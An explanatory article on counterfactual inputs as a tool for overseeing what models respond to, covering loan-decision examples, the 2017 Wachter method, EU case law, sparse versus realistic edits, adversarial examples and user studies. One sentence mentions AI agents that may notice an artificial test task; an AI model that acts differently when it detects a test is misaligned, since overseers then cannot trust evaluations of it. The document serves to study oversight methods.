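# Counterfactual inputs as a tool for overseeing what capable models are sensitive to

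## What a counterfactual input is and what it can tell an overseer

A bank's model rejects a loan application from someone who earns £30,000 a year. An employee copies the application, changes only the income, to £45,000, and runs the copy through the same model. This time the model approves the loan. The copy is a counterfactual input, which is an input that has been copied, changed in some way and run through the same model to see whether the output changes. The bank could then tell the applicant that it would have offered them the loan if they had earned £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) call such a statement a counterfactual explanation, and use these two incomes to illustrate it in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*.

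An overseer here is anyone who has to find out what a model responds to, such as a regulator looking at a lender, an outside auditor, or safety staff at the company that built the model. Modern models have millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can tell why a model made a decision just by looking at them. A counterfactual input avoids this problem because the overseer only has to compare the model's output on two inputs. Researchers now use the method on credit-scoring models with a handful of inputs and on language models that write code.

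Several terms describe how good a counterfactual is. It is valid if it changes the model's output as claimed. The £45,000 application is valid, but a £40,000 version that the model still rejects would not be. Sparsity is how few features (or words, in a text) the counterfactual changes, and the £45,000 application changes only one. Proximity is how close the counterfactual is to the original under a stated distance measure. Someone has to choose that measure, because there is no natural way to weigh £15,000 of income against two years in a job. Realism, which many papers call plausibility, is how much the counterfactual resembles inputs the model meets in practice. An application with a high income and no employer may be close to the original but unlike any the bank receives. *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for comparing methods that generate counterfactuals, measures validity as the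 share of inputs for which a method reaches the desired outcome, sparsity as the number of features changed, proximity as the straight-line distance from the original, and realism as the average distance to the nearest examples in the training data. Improving one of these properties can worsen another, so no single number ranks the methods.

Recourse is what a person could change to get a better decision. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) gives the example of a lender that advises a rejected applicant to raise their credit score by 50 points. Raising a credit score takes months, and by then the lender may have replaced the model with one that still rejects the applicant. Some valid counterfactuals offer no recourse because nobody can act on them, such as one that requires the applicant to be younger. These problems matter less to an overseer who only wants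 to know what the model responds to. For that purpose, a counterfactual that changes someone's age or race may be the most useful kind.

### Finding the smallest change

Plenty of changes would reverse the loan decision, including absurd ones such as an income of ten million pounds. Wachter and colleagues therefore looked for the closest input that produces the desired output. Write $x$ for the original input, $x'$ for the altered copy, $f(x')$ for the model's output on the copy and $y'$ for the output one would like to see. Their method solves

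$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

The squared term penalises missing the desired output and is zero when the copy hits the target exactly. The term $d(x,x')$ is the distance from the original, and $\lambda$ sets how much a miss counts compared with that distance. If $\lambda$ were small and fixed, the search could return an input that is near the original but misses the target. Maximising over $\lambda$ prevents this, because a large enough $\lambda$ makes even a slight miss outweigh any distance. In practice the researchers solve for $x'$, raise $\lambda$, and solve again until the output is close enough, so a small error can remain. In an example about diabetes risk, the target score was 0.5 and the counterfactuals they printed scored 0.51.

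The model's weights stay fixed, and the optimiser that normally adjusts them to fit the data adjusts the input instead. The search can get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best, so it starts from several random points and keeps the best result. The other results can serve as additional counterfactuals for the same person.

For the distance they suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

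where $k$ runs over the features and $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$. To compute it, take the feature's median in the dataset, measure how far each person is from that median, and take the median of those gaps. Dividing by this number puts all features on a common scale. Suppose the median gap is £10,000 for income and one for the number of credit cards. A £15,000 raise then adds 1.5 to the distance and closing two cards adds 2, so the raise counts as the smaller change. Using medians keeps a few extreme incomes from distorting the scale. Using absolute differences, as opposed to squared ones, favours solutions in which most features do not change at all, and a short list of changes is easier for an applicant to read.

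The choice of distance can determine whether a counterfactual is useful. The same paper tests a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and their score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT). It looks for the closest counterfactual that would make the prediction exactly average. One student had a GPA of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3. With a plain squared distance, the closest counterfactual had a GPA of 8.4, which is off the scale. GPAs span a much smaller range than exam scores, so a jump of several GPA points counted as a small change. With the MAD-scaled distance, the closest counterfactual for the same student and network kept the GPA at 2.7 and raised the LSAT score to 34.9.

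According to Ganesh and colleagues, the closest input that flips the decision is still a popular definition in recourse research. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) still measures proximity with the MAD-scaled distance.

### The legal origin

The original motive was European data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed over whether this gives people a right to an explanation of the decision made about them. Only a recital mentions such an explanation, and, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, recitals are not binding. Wachter and colleagues thought no binding right existed. They also saw practical obstacles to creating one, because complex models are hard to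 explain to lay people, and companies want to protect trade secrets and keep applicants from gaming the system.

They proposed telling people what would have changed a model's decision, instead of trying to explain how the model works. They argued that this could help someone understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, while revealing very little about the model. They wanted companies to provide these explanations for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not the GDPR's narrow definition of an automated decision applied.

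The phrase "without opening the black box" describes only what the applicant has to look at. The optimiser that searches for a counterfactual uses the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each input, and getting them normally requires access to the model itself. Checking a finished counterfactual only requires submitting it and reading the answer, so with this method an outside auditor can check a counterfactual much more easily than find one.

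In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered the case of a woman in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The phone operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that, oddly, suggested very good credit standing, and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally.

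The Court held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", contrary to the 2017 reading. It held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the process satisfies that right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. For credit profiling, it said that the national court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result.

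So the Court accepts information of this kind, but in cautious terms. The sentence does not use the word "counterfactual" or require the smallest change, and it leaves the decision to the national court. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), keeps the same "could". Elsewhere the judgment requires that the person be able to understand which of her data the company used, and a single statement about income would not tell her that. *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (Data Protection Report, 2025) reads the judgment as envisaging a "local or counterfactual explanation", and warns that with black-box models such explanations may be expensive to produce and only approximate. The worry about approximation seems to apply better to simplified stand-ins for a model, because a company can confirm a counterfactual exactly by running the model on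 it.

The Austrian case also shows why somebody should check such explanations. The explanation the woman received indicated good credit, but the operator acted on an assessment that indicated the opposite. If a company claims that a full answer would expose trade secrets, the Court requires it to give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

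### Three uses of the same operation

Editing an input and rerunning the model can answer quite different questions, and studies do not always keep them apart.

One use is to search for any change that flips the output, without naming a factor beforehand, as the method in the 2017 paper does. The search stops only when it finds a flip, so the overseer learns from which features had to change. The features that stayed the same may matter too. In the law school example, the closest counterfactual for each of the two black students included changing their race to white, which is evidence that the predictions depended on race. Race never changed for the three white students, so someone who saw only their results might wrongly conclude that the same network ignored race. Wachter and colleagues say explicitly that an unchanged attribute is not evidence of irrelevance.

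A more direct way to find out whether race matters is to choose that factor in advance, change it, and see whether the output changes. Wachter and colleagues contrast their approach with work on fairness by Kusner and colleagues, who call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different race or sex. In this kind of test, an unchanged output is informative, at least about that input. But the auditor learns only about factors that somebody thought to test.

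Counterfactual inputs can also test an explanation of a model's behavior. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The model wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. One explanation is that the names "max" and "min" misled it. If so, the mistake should disappear when the parameters are renamed "a" and "b", and it very nearly did. Karvonen and colleagues take their general standard, counterfactual simulatability, from earlier work by Chen and colleagues. It measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output on edited inputs. Passing such a test does not prove an explanation right, because a different explanation might have led to the same prediction. Karvonen and colleagues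 treat only the measured outcomes as ground truth, and expect many of their written explanations to be incomplete or partly wrong.

Their own pipeline combines all of these uses. An AI agent runs between 5 and 15 experiments on a prompt, each testing a suspected factor, to find one that matters. The results later serve to grade predictions about the model. This is a sensible way to work, but the most striking result from fifteen edits is more likely to be due to chance than an equally striking result from a single edit.

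### When the model answers differently each time

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a mistake on one run and a correct answer on the next. A single comparison before and after an edit is therefore weak evidence of the edit's effect, because the difference may be luck. The usual remedy is to define the behaviour as a yes/no question, sample many responses to each version of the prompt, and compare behaviour rates. A behaviour rate is the share of responses to a prompt in which the behaviour occurs, and the effect of an edit is the change in that rate. Gemma misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses to the original prompt (87%) and in 1 of 30 after the renaming (3%), so the effect was a drop of about 83 percentage points. The flipped loan decision is the simple case in which the approval rate goes from 0 to 100%.

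Researchers still have to decide how large a shift in the rate counts as a change in behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues label an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moved by at least 50 points and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15, and leave out the cases in between. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses the same pipeline with 10 responses per prompt, and part of its training data consists of edits that moved the rate by at least 50 points or at most 10.

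With few responses, it is hard to tell whether an edit changed the model's behaviour. Suppose an edit has no effect, and the behaviour occurs half the time with either version of the prompt. With 10 responses to each version, chance alone will produce a gap of 50 percentage points or more about once in 24 comparisons. With 30 responses to each, that happens about once in 7,000. Small samples can also hide a real effect. If two sets of 10 responses differ by at most 10 percentage points, their counts differ by one response or none, which could easily happen even if the edit had a modest effect.

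A large and repeatable effect can still be uninformative. Karvonen and colleagues mention generated stories in which the protagonist's name switched from "Sarah" to "Anna" after minor changes to the prompt. The output depended on the wording, but no one can currently explain or predict how.

### What a counterfactual leaves open

A counterfactual describes the model, which may be wrong about the world. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person who finds someone trustworthy because they are a Capricorn. A different birthday would have changed this opinion, but we would learn nothing about Capricorns from that. In the same way, the £45,000 counterfactual shows that the model's decision depends on income, not that higher incomes cause people to repay their loans.

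The counterfactual also does not show what would happen if the applicant actually earned more. A raise might come with a new job, and so with a shorter employment record, which may count against the applicant. The 2017 method ignores such links by treating features as independent. Its inventors defended this partly by arguing that people can use counterfactuals to spot errors in their data, and a typing error in one field does not alter the others. They also thought it unrealistic to expect companies to build accurate causal models and explain them to lay people. The simplification does limited harm when an overseer is asking how the model treats the inputs it receives, but it could matter a great deal to an applicant planning the next two years.

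Testing a claim about the world would require a different experiment. For a model that classifies medical images, *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* describes altering the real object to match the counterfactual and checking whether its true class, such as disease status, also changes. Researchers can rarely do this because they cannot produce a patient with the altered anatomy.

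A counterfactual also applies to only one input. In the law school example, a student with a GPA of 3.7 would have reached the average prediction with an LSAT score of 32.4, while a student with a GPA of 2.4 would have needed a score of 35.8 and a different race. Neither score is a threshold for other students, and £45,000 may be the wrong figure for the next applicant. Wachter and colleagues expected large-scale statistical analysis to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions would.

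There is experimental evidence that people mistake what would change a model's prediction for what would change the real outcome. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) describes an experiment in which 93 people were asked to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Of the nine factors they considered, some plausibly cause higher pay (an advanced degree), some are more likely results of it (renting a penthouse), and some look irrelevant (owning an office plant). A control group of 30 heard nothing about AI. A second group of 31 learned that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. The remaining 32 also saw a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. On scales from 0 to 100, everyone rated how well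 each factor goes along with a higher salary, and whether they would recommend that Tom act on it. The study used the recommendation rating as its measure of causal belief.

People who saw the counterfactuals gave higher recommendation ratings than either other group (p < .001 for both comparisons). Seeing the prediction alone made no significant difference to these ratings (p = .74). Compared with the prediction alone, the counterfactuals did not significantly change how well people thought the factors predict salary (p = .36). This suggests that the explanations specifically shifted beliefs about what causes higher pay. The effect was small. Group membership accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings, and there was no effect for education and employment sector, where ratings were already high. Because the researchers made up the factors and the explanations, the study cannot show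 how strongly a real model's counterfactuals would mislead people, or whether trained auditors would make the same mistake.

A second experiment with 271 people repeated the design and gave half the participants a note saying that AI systems learn correlations, and that the factors they use do not necessarily cause higher salaries. Without the note, the counterfactuals again raised recommendation ratings. With it, the ratings were significantly lower (p = .01) and no longer differed significantly from those of people who had seen only the prediction.

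## Small changes and realistic changes

In the loan example, the bank changed the applicant's income and left everything else alone. But people who earn more also tend to have more savings and longer careers, so an application that differs only in income may be unlike most that the bank receives. The bank could instead make the altered application resemble a typical successful one. Several entries would then change at once, and if the decision flipped, the bank could not tell which of them the model had responded to.

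The closest counterfactual often does not resemble real data, because the search penalises only distance from the original. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 14 methods on 18 datasets, reports that validity and closeness alone often lead to unrealistic or impractical explanations. Many newer methods therefore penalise unrealistic inputs, or search only among inputs that resemble the training data. But *PAR* (2026), which tests a method of this kind on three datasets about income and credit, reports that greater realism often requires moving further from the original, whichever method is used.

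### An example with two features

Suppose a lender looks only at income and savings. It standardises both, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Across applicants, the two have a correlation of 0.9. The lender approves a loan when

$$2\times\text{income}+\text{savings}\ \ge\ 3$$

An applicant who is average in both, at (0, 0), scores 0, and the lender rejects her.

A unit of income adds twice as much to the score as a unit of savings, so the smallest total change is to raise income alone, to 1.5. The sparse counterfactual is therefore (1.5, 0), an applicant with a high income and average savings. Among applicants with an income of 1.5, savings average about 1.35 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so savings of 0 are about three standard deviations below the mean for that income.

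The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a combination of values is, given the correlation $\rho$ between them:

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{z_1^2-2\rho z_1z_2+z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the standardised income and savings. Because of the middle term, a high income with high savings counts as less unusual than a high income with low savings. For (1.5, 0) the distance is $\sqrt{2.25/0.19}$, or 3.44. If the two features follow a joint normal distribution, the share of applicants who lie further out is $e^{-D^2/2}$, or about 0.3%.

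The most realistic counterfactual is the approved point with the smallest Mahalanobis distance, at about (1.01, 0.98). Its total change is 1.99, a third more than the sparse counterfactual's, but about 59% of applicants are more unusual than this point. The table also includes the counterfactual closest in a straight line.

| Counterfactual | Income | Savings | Total change | Mahalanobis distance | Applicants further out |
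|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.44 | 0.3% |
| Closest in a straight line | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.63 | 27% |
| Most realistic | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.99 | 1.02 | 59% |

Suppose an overseer doesn't know the lender's rule and sees only approvals and rejections. The flip at (1.5, 0) proves that the model responds to income, because nothing else changed. The flip at (1.01, 0.98) proves much less, because it would also have occurred with a model that used only income and approved everyone with at least 1, or with a model that used only savings and approved everyone with at least 0.9.

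The sparse counterfactual has a different weakness. A lender with a similar model may reject it, because models that treat ordinary applicants almost identically can differ a lot on unusual ones. A second lender might weigh both features equally and approve applicants when 1.5 × income + 1.5 × savings reaches 3. The two lenders would disagree about only one applicant in 70, but the second would score the sparse counterfactual at 2.25 and clearly reject it. It would score the realistic counterfactual at 2.98, so a tiny further improvement would satisfy both lenders.

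### Which counterfactuals survive a change of model

*On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) studied this problem with real credit data. "Predictive multiplicity" means that several models are about equally accurate on the same task, so the choice between them is partly arbitrary. The paper compares sparse counterfactuals, which it defines as the closest inputs that get the desired decision, with "data support" counterfactuals, which must also have a probability above zero under the true data distribution.

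An extra condition can never make the closest solution closer, so data support costs at least as much as sparsity. The researchers also derived a limit on the extra cost. Write $c_S$ for the size of the sparse change and $c_D$ for the size of the change with data support. If a generative model captures the data perfectly, then

$$c_D<2\,c_S$$

They expect a larger gap in practice, because real generative models are imperfect. Taken literally, their definition of data support is also very lenient. Under a normal distribution every combination has some probability, so even (1.5, 0) would qualify.

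A second result gives an upper bound on the average change people need to make to be approved by two models, $f$ and $g$, for example because the lender replaces one with the other. The bound grows with the models' errors on the people they reject and with the average gap between their scores, $|f(x)-g(x)|$, over everyone whom at least one of them rejects. Equal overall accuracy therefore does not guarantee that the change needed is small. The actual average change may be much smaller than the bound.

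The researchers used two credit datasets. Give Me Some Credit has 10 features per person, and HELOC, which covers home-equity credit lines, has 23. They compared two sparse methods with their own method from *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019). Their method trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. It then searches among the compressed versions, which keeps the counterfactuals similar to real records. The researchers generated counterfactuals for one model and tested them on others with similar error rates, including models of a different type (linear models and random forests, which combine many decision trees).

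The autoencoder's counterfactuals remained valid more often than the sparse ones on both datasets and for almost all models, though on HELOC they did slightly worse in the move from a random forest to a linear model. The autoencoder's counterfactuals also required larger changes, as the theory predicts. The paper measured these changes by how many percentiles a person would have to move within the population, both in total and for the largest change.

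Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022), in *NICE*, found a similar pattern on 40 datasets. Their method first finds the most similar real case that the model correctly places in the other class. One version returns that case as the counterfactual. The others copy its values into the original case one at a time until the decision flips, choosing each step to favour sparsity, closeness or realism. The researchers made counterfactuals for a neural network and checked whether a random forest trained on the same data also gave the new decision. It did for 94.3% of the real cases used as counterfactuals, 81.3% of the counterfactuals built for realism and 68.3% of those built for sparsity. For counterfactuals made for the forest and checked on the network, the figures were 80.9%, 69.6% and 64.4%.

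Part of this advantage may be an artefact. The second model had trained on the same real cases with their correct labels, which would also give some help to edits that copy more from those cases. Less realistic counterfactuals can also work on a different model. When the researchers started from the random forest, a method called DiCE produced the counterfactuals furthest from real cases, yet 76% of them worked on the neural network.

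### The overlap with adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to see, so that a model gets it wrong. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points out that the same optimisation can produce both counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples, since both involve searching for an input close to the original that the model classifies differently.

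Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, showed how close the match can be. They treated the model as linear in the neighbourhood of the input, with a score $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$ and a target score $s$. With suitable settings, the 2017 counterfactual method and two well-known attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, all make the same change:

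$$\delta=\frac{s-f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

In the income and savings example, the weights $w$ are (2, 1), the applicant is 3 points short, and $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is 5, so the change is (1.2, 0.6), the middle row of the table. An attacker who wants to fool the lender and an employee who wants to explain the rejection could end up with the same edited application.

Freiesleben distinguishes counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples mainly by whether the model is wrong about the edited input. If an applicant earns more and really becomes creditworthy, the model is right to approve the loan. In one of his examples, an applicant instead gets the loan by claiming two more pets than she has, which the bank is unlikely to check. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, regard the two procedures as formally equivalent and distinguish them by what the changes mean to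 people. An applicant can make sense of a higher income, but hardly anyone could make sense of a list of slightly brighter pixels.

In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and used three methods to turn an image of a 9 into a 7. The network classified all three results as a 7 with very high probability. The closest counterfactual looked almost exactly like the original 9, and the second looked like an adversarial example. The third looked much more like a real 7, but its method used a separate generative model that had learned what digits look like. Its realistic appearance may therefore reflect that generative model more than the network. Altmeyer and colleagues propose that a counterfactual should be faithful, meaning consistent with what the model has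 learned about the data, and only as realistic as the model permits.

The least realistic results may matter most to someone deciding whether to trust the network, because they show that it will classify an obvious 9 as a 7. How much we can infer from such errors about its ordinary behaviour depends on why adversarial examples exist, which is disputed. Freiesleben describes several theories. Szegedy and colleagues thought that adversarial examples occupy regions of very low probability, which neither the training data nor the test data cover. If so, we can infer little from the errors about how the network handles the images it usually receives. Ilyas and colleagues argued that models learn patterns that predict the correct label but that people do not use. In that case the network also relies on these patterns for ordinary images, so the errors are evidence about its everyday decisions.

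A method can find realistic counterfactuals for a model that remains highly vulnerable to unrealistic ones, as Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Training*. They tried to improve the model instead of the search, by generating counterfactuals during training and penalising the model when these differed from real examples of the target class. This reduced their measure of how unrealistic the counterfactuals were by up to 90% and made the models more robust to adversarial examples. So if a search keeps returning absurd counterfactuals, the model may be at fault and not only the method.

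### What each kind of edit is good for

The main argument for sparse edits is that they isolate causes. A model of this kind computes its output only from its inputs, so if changing one input changes the output, that input caused the change, even if the edited application looks odd. A regulator who asks whether a lender's model uses race needs this evidence. Race correlates with address, income and schooling, and a copy of the application that also changed those to look realistic would mix their effects with the effect of race.

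Odd inputs also occur in practice. A lender with a million applicants would receive about 2,700 applications at least as unusual as (1.5, 0), and people can create odd inputs on purpose, as with the pets. An unrealistic edit can also expose a flaw that affects ordinary people. Pawelczyk and colleagues give the example of a rejected 36-year-old who had made three payments 30 to 59 days late and four more than 90 days late. One of the sparse methods suggested reducing the payments 30 to 59 days late from three to two and adding two that were 60 to 89 days late. Pawelczyk and colleagues rightly treat this recommendation as nonsensical, but the method penalises every change, so it would add late payments only if they raised the score. An overseer should suspect that the model rewards some late payments, and could check by changing only the number of payments 60 to 89 days late for other applicants.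 The other sparse method suggested −0.13 real-estate loans for the same person, which is useless as advice and probably also as evidence, since no applicant could have such a record.

Sparse edits can still mislead if features interact. The lender in the example adds up two terms, so a unit of income has the same effect at every level of savings. A neural network might treat a high income as a good sign in someone with high savings, but as a sign of fraud in someone with none. Raising only the income of an applicant with no savings would then correctly show how the network treats such applicants, though hardly any exist.

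Realistic edits are better for predicting how a model will behave in use. Most applicants resemble the training data, which constrain the model's behaviour more tightly for such cases. A flip at (1.01, 0.98) shows how the lender treats a common kind of applicant, and the experiments above suggest that it is more likely to remain after the next update. Realism matters for similar reasons when auditors test hiring models and when researchers test AI agents that may notice an artificial task.

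The conflict is sharpest for applicants who are far from approval. A lender explaining a rejection has to start from the person it rejected, but an overseer can often choose which applicants to edit. An applicant at (0.9, 0.9) has a score of 2.7, and raising only their income, by 0.15, is enough for approval. About 57% of applicants are more unusual than the edited applicant. This edit isolates income and is realistic, but it only shows how the lender treats borderline cases.

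For an applicant who is far from approval, an overseer could start from the realistic counterfactual and undo one change at a time. The lender would reject both (1.01, 0) and (0, 0.98), so neither change is enough alone. Both inputs are somewhat unusual, with 7% and 8% of applicants further out, but much less so than (1.5, 0). An overseer who can see scores as well as decisions would also find that undoing the income change lowers the score by about twice as much as undoing the savings change, which shows their relative weight.

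### Hidden assumptions

Both kinds of counterfactual are less useful as advice than they may appear. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, examined explanations that highlight a few features and leave out the rest. These include counterfactuals and the lists of main reasons that US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants. They found four assumptions that are easy to overlook:

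- A change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do.
- The training data are enough to compare changes in different features.
- Advice about one decision can ignore the rest of a person's life.
- The model stays the same over time, responds to each feature in only one direction, and gives yes-or-no answers.

A counterfactual that changes only one feature can fail to match what happens when a person acts, because one action often changes several features, as when a raise comes with a new job. Someone who instead waits for a raise in their current job also gains time in that job, and may then need less extra income than in the counterfactual. Realistic counterfactuals do not solve this problem, because they reflect how features vary between people rather than what happens when one person acts. For example, people with higher incomes may usually have more savings, but a raise does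 not immediately increase a person's savings.

The second assumption affects every method that puts features on a common scale, including the median-based distance from 2017. On a scale based on one lender's data, $5,000 of income might count as much as a year in a job, while on a competitor's scale it might take $10,000. The two lenders could then recommend different "smallest" changes to the same person, and neither scale measures how hard the changes are. The fourth assumption can fail too. A model might score people who have spent two to four years in their job higher than people who have stayed for five or more, so an applicant who overshoots the target could end up worse off.

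Their warning about race matters most for oversight. Methods that look for changes people can easily make will avoid features that nobody can change. They may therefore conceal that a decision largely depended on race, and lead applicants to believe that the outcome was under their control. An overseer who receives only the explanations written for applicants could miss the dependence on race that they are looking for.

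### Tests on users

Researchers have often defended sparse or realistic counterfactuals by saying that people find them easier to understand or more convincing, but they have rarely tested this. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, surveyed 100 methods and reported that only 21% had undergone user testing (another passage in the paper counts 25 of the 100). Only seven of the papers compared one method with another in a user study. Many studies compared giving people counterfactuals with giving them no explanation, which cannot show which kind of counterfactual is better. Keane and colleagues also describe work by Förster and colleagues, whose participants preferred counterfactuals with two or three changes to sparser ones with only one.

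*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) later compared small and realistic changes directly, using a game. Players fed a group of aliens mixtures of five plants, and a model determined whether the group grew or shrank. After every second round, players saw which mixtures would have worked better. For 40 of the 74 players in the final analysis, these were the closest better mixtures. For the other 34, they had to come from the model's training data. Players who saw the closest mixtures ended up with more aliens, although the researchers had expected the other group to learn more. The difference became significant in the last two of the 12 rounds. The groups did not differ significantly in how helpful they found the feedback or in how well they could identify the plants that mattered.

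This is some evidence that small changes are better for learning how a model responds, which is close to what an overseer wants to do. But the researchers built their dataset from every possible mixture of plants in equal numbers, then trained the model on a sample of it. The plants were therefore uncorrelated, and a mixture was missing from the training data only by chance. In a credit dataset, a combination may be missing because almost no one has it. The game left out this reason for wanting realistic counterfactuals, so its result may not carry over to lending.

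Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked which advice people would prefer to follow. They showed 20 online workers 20 rejected loan applications, each with two ways to get approval. One was closer to the original application under an ordinary distance measure, and the other was closer under a measure that weighted each feature by how hard the researchers thought it was to change. People chose the option that was closer under the ordinary measure in about 64% of cases, where guessing would give 50%, and the option that changed fewer features in about 69%. Because the researchers only used pairs on which the two measures disagreed, these figures do not show how well closeness predicts preferences in general.

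The workers disagreed with the researchers' weights and with each other. One would rather move from the private sector to a government job than ask for a smaller loan. After a second study with 41 people, Choudhury and colleagues built a model that gives each person their own weights and their own limits on acceptable changes. It predicted people's choices with 84% accuracy. This supports Barocas and colleagues' argument that no scale taken from the training data can stand in for individual circumstances.

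*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) uses a dataset in which 206 people rated 30 counterfactuals on eight qualities, including feasibility, trust and overall satisfaction. Ratings like these don't measure whether a reader could predict the model's next decision, which would matter more to an auditor.

User testing still seems to be rare across explainable AI research. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found 128 (0.7%) with any kind of human study. This figure is not comparable with the 21% in the earlier survey, because the search covered every paper with relevant keywords, not just papers on new counterfactual methods.

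### What tabular models can and cannot show

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tabular models, where every input is a row with the same columns. The conflict is easy to study in these models because changing one feature has a clear meaning, a program can measure the size of each change, and an auditor can run thousands of edited rows with little compute. Researchers can also write the decision rule themselves and check whether a method recovers it.

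Realism is harder to measure than distance, even for tabular data. Brughmans and colleagues found that four measures of distance ranked methods almost identically, with correlations above 0.9, while their measures of realism agreed less well. All measures of realism also depend on the data collected. If a credit dataset includes few self-employed people, an ordinary self-employed applicant will look unrealistic. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, concludes that no single method is best, since the criteria often conflict.

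The experiments also provide little evidence about what happens to people who follow the advice. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured the difficulty of changes in percentiles rather than in months or money. They tested whether a different model would accept the edited record, but not whether anyone could make the changes.

Overseers of language models face a bigger difficulty because text is not divided into separate variables, as a table is divided into columns. Replacing one word can change a sentence's tone, grammar and length along with the factor of interest, so whoever writes the edit has to decide what counts as a single change.

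## Why valid counterfactuals for the same decision disagree

Two people can explain the same rejection differently and both be right about the model. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) give an example in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. A lender's model rejects an applicant who is 25 and earns €25,000. It would approve her if she earned €40,000 more and were 10 years older, or if she were 70 with her present income.

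The table includes a third option from the same example. It shows two ways of measuring distance, assuming that €1,000 counts as much as one year.

| Change | Income | Age | Features changed | Sum of changes | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €40,000 and 10 years | €65,000 | 35 | 2 | 50 | 41.2 |
| €55,000 and 35 years | €80,000 | 60 | 2 | 90 | 65.2 |
| 45 years | €25,000 | 70 | 1 | 45 | 45 |

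Changing age alone is the sparsest counterfactual. The raise with 10 extra years is the closest in straight-line distance, but not when we add up the changes. If a year counted as much as €2,000, that combination would be the closest by both measures. So even two people who agree that the closest counterfactual is best may report different features.

Being told to turn 70 is useless to the applicant, but an overseer would learn more from that counterfactual than from the other two, because it changes only age.

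### How often methods disagree

Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, measured this problem on 40 tabular datasets. For each dataset, they trained a random forest and a neural network, then explained both models' predictions on 200 cases using ten counterfactual methods and two explanation methods of other kinds, which produced 192,000 explanations in total. Four of the ten counterfactual methods were versions of NICE, the method described above that starts from a similar real case.

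One case comes from the Adult dataset, which researchers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The model predicted that a 26-year-old woman earned less. One of the ten methods found no counterfactual for her. Of the other nine, two changed her sex, four changed her race, and three changed neither. Two methods changed only her capital gains, from zero to $8,614. Together, the nine counterfactuals changed 13 of the 14 features, but no feature changed in all nine.

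For each case, the researchers calculated the share of features that at least one counterfactual method left unchanged, which averaged 99.6% for both models. The share that at least one method changed averaged 62.1% for the forests and 63.3% for the networks, and ranged from about 20% to 100% across datasets. Someone who can choose the method can therefore keep almost any feature out of an explanation, and can often get a particular feature in. These figures cover all features, so they do not measure how often someone could include or avoid a sensitive one such as race.

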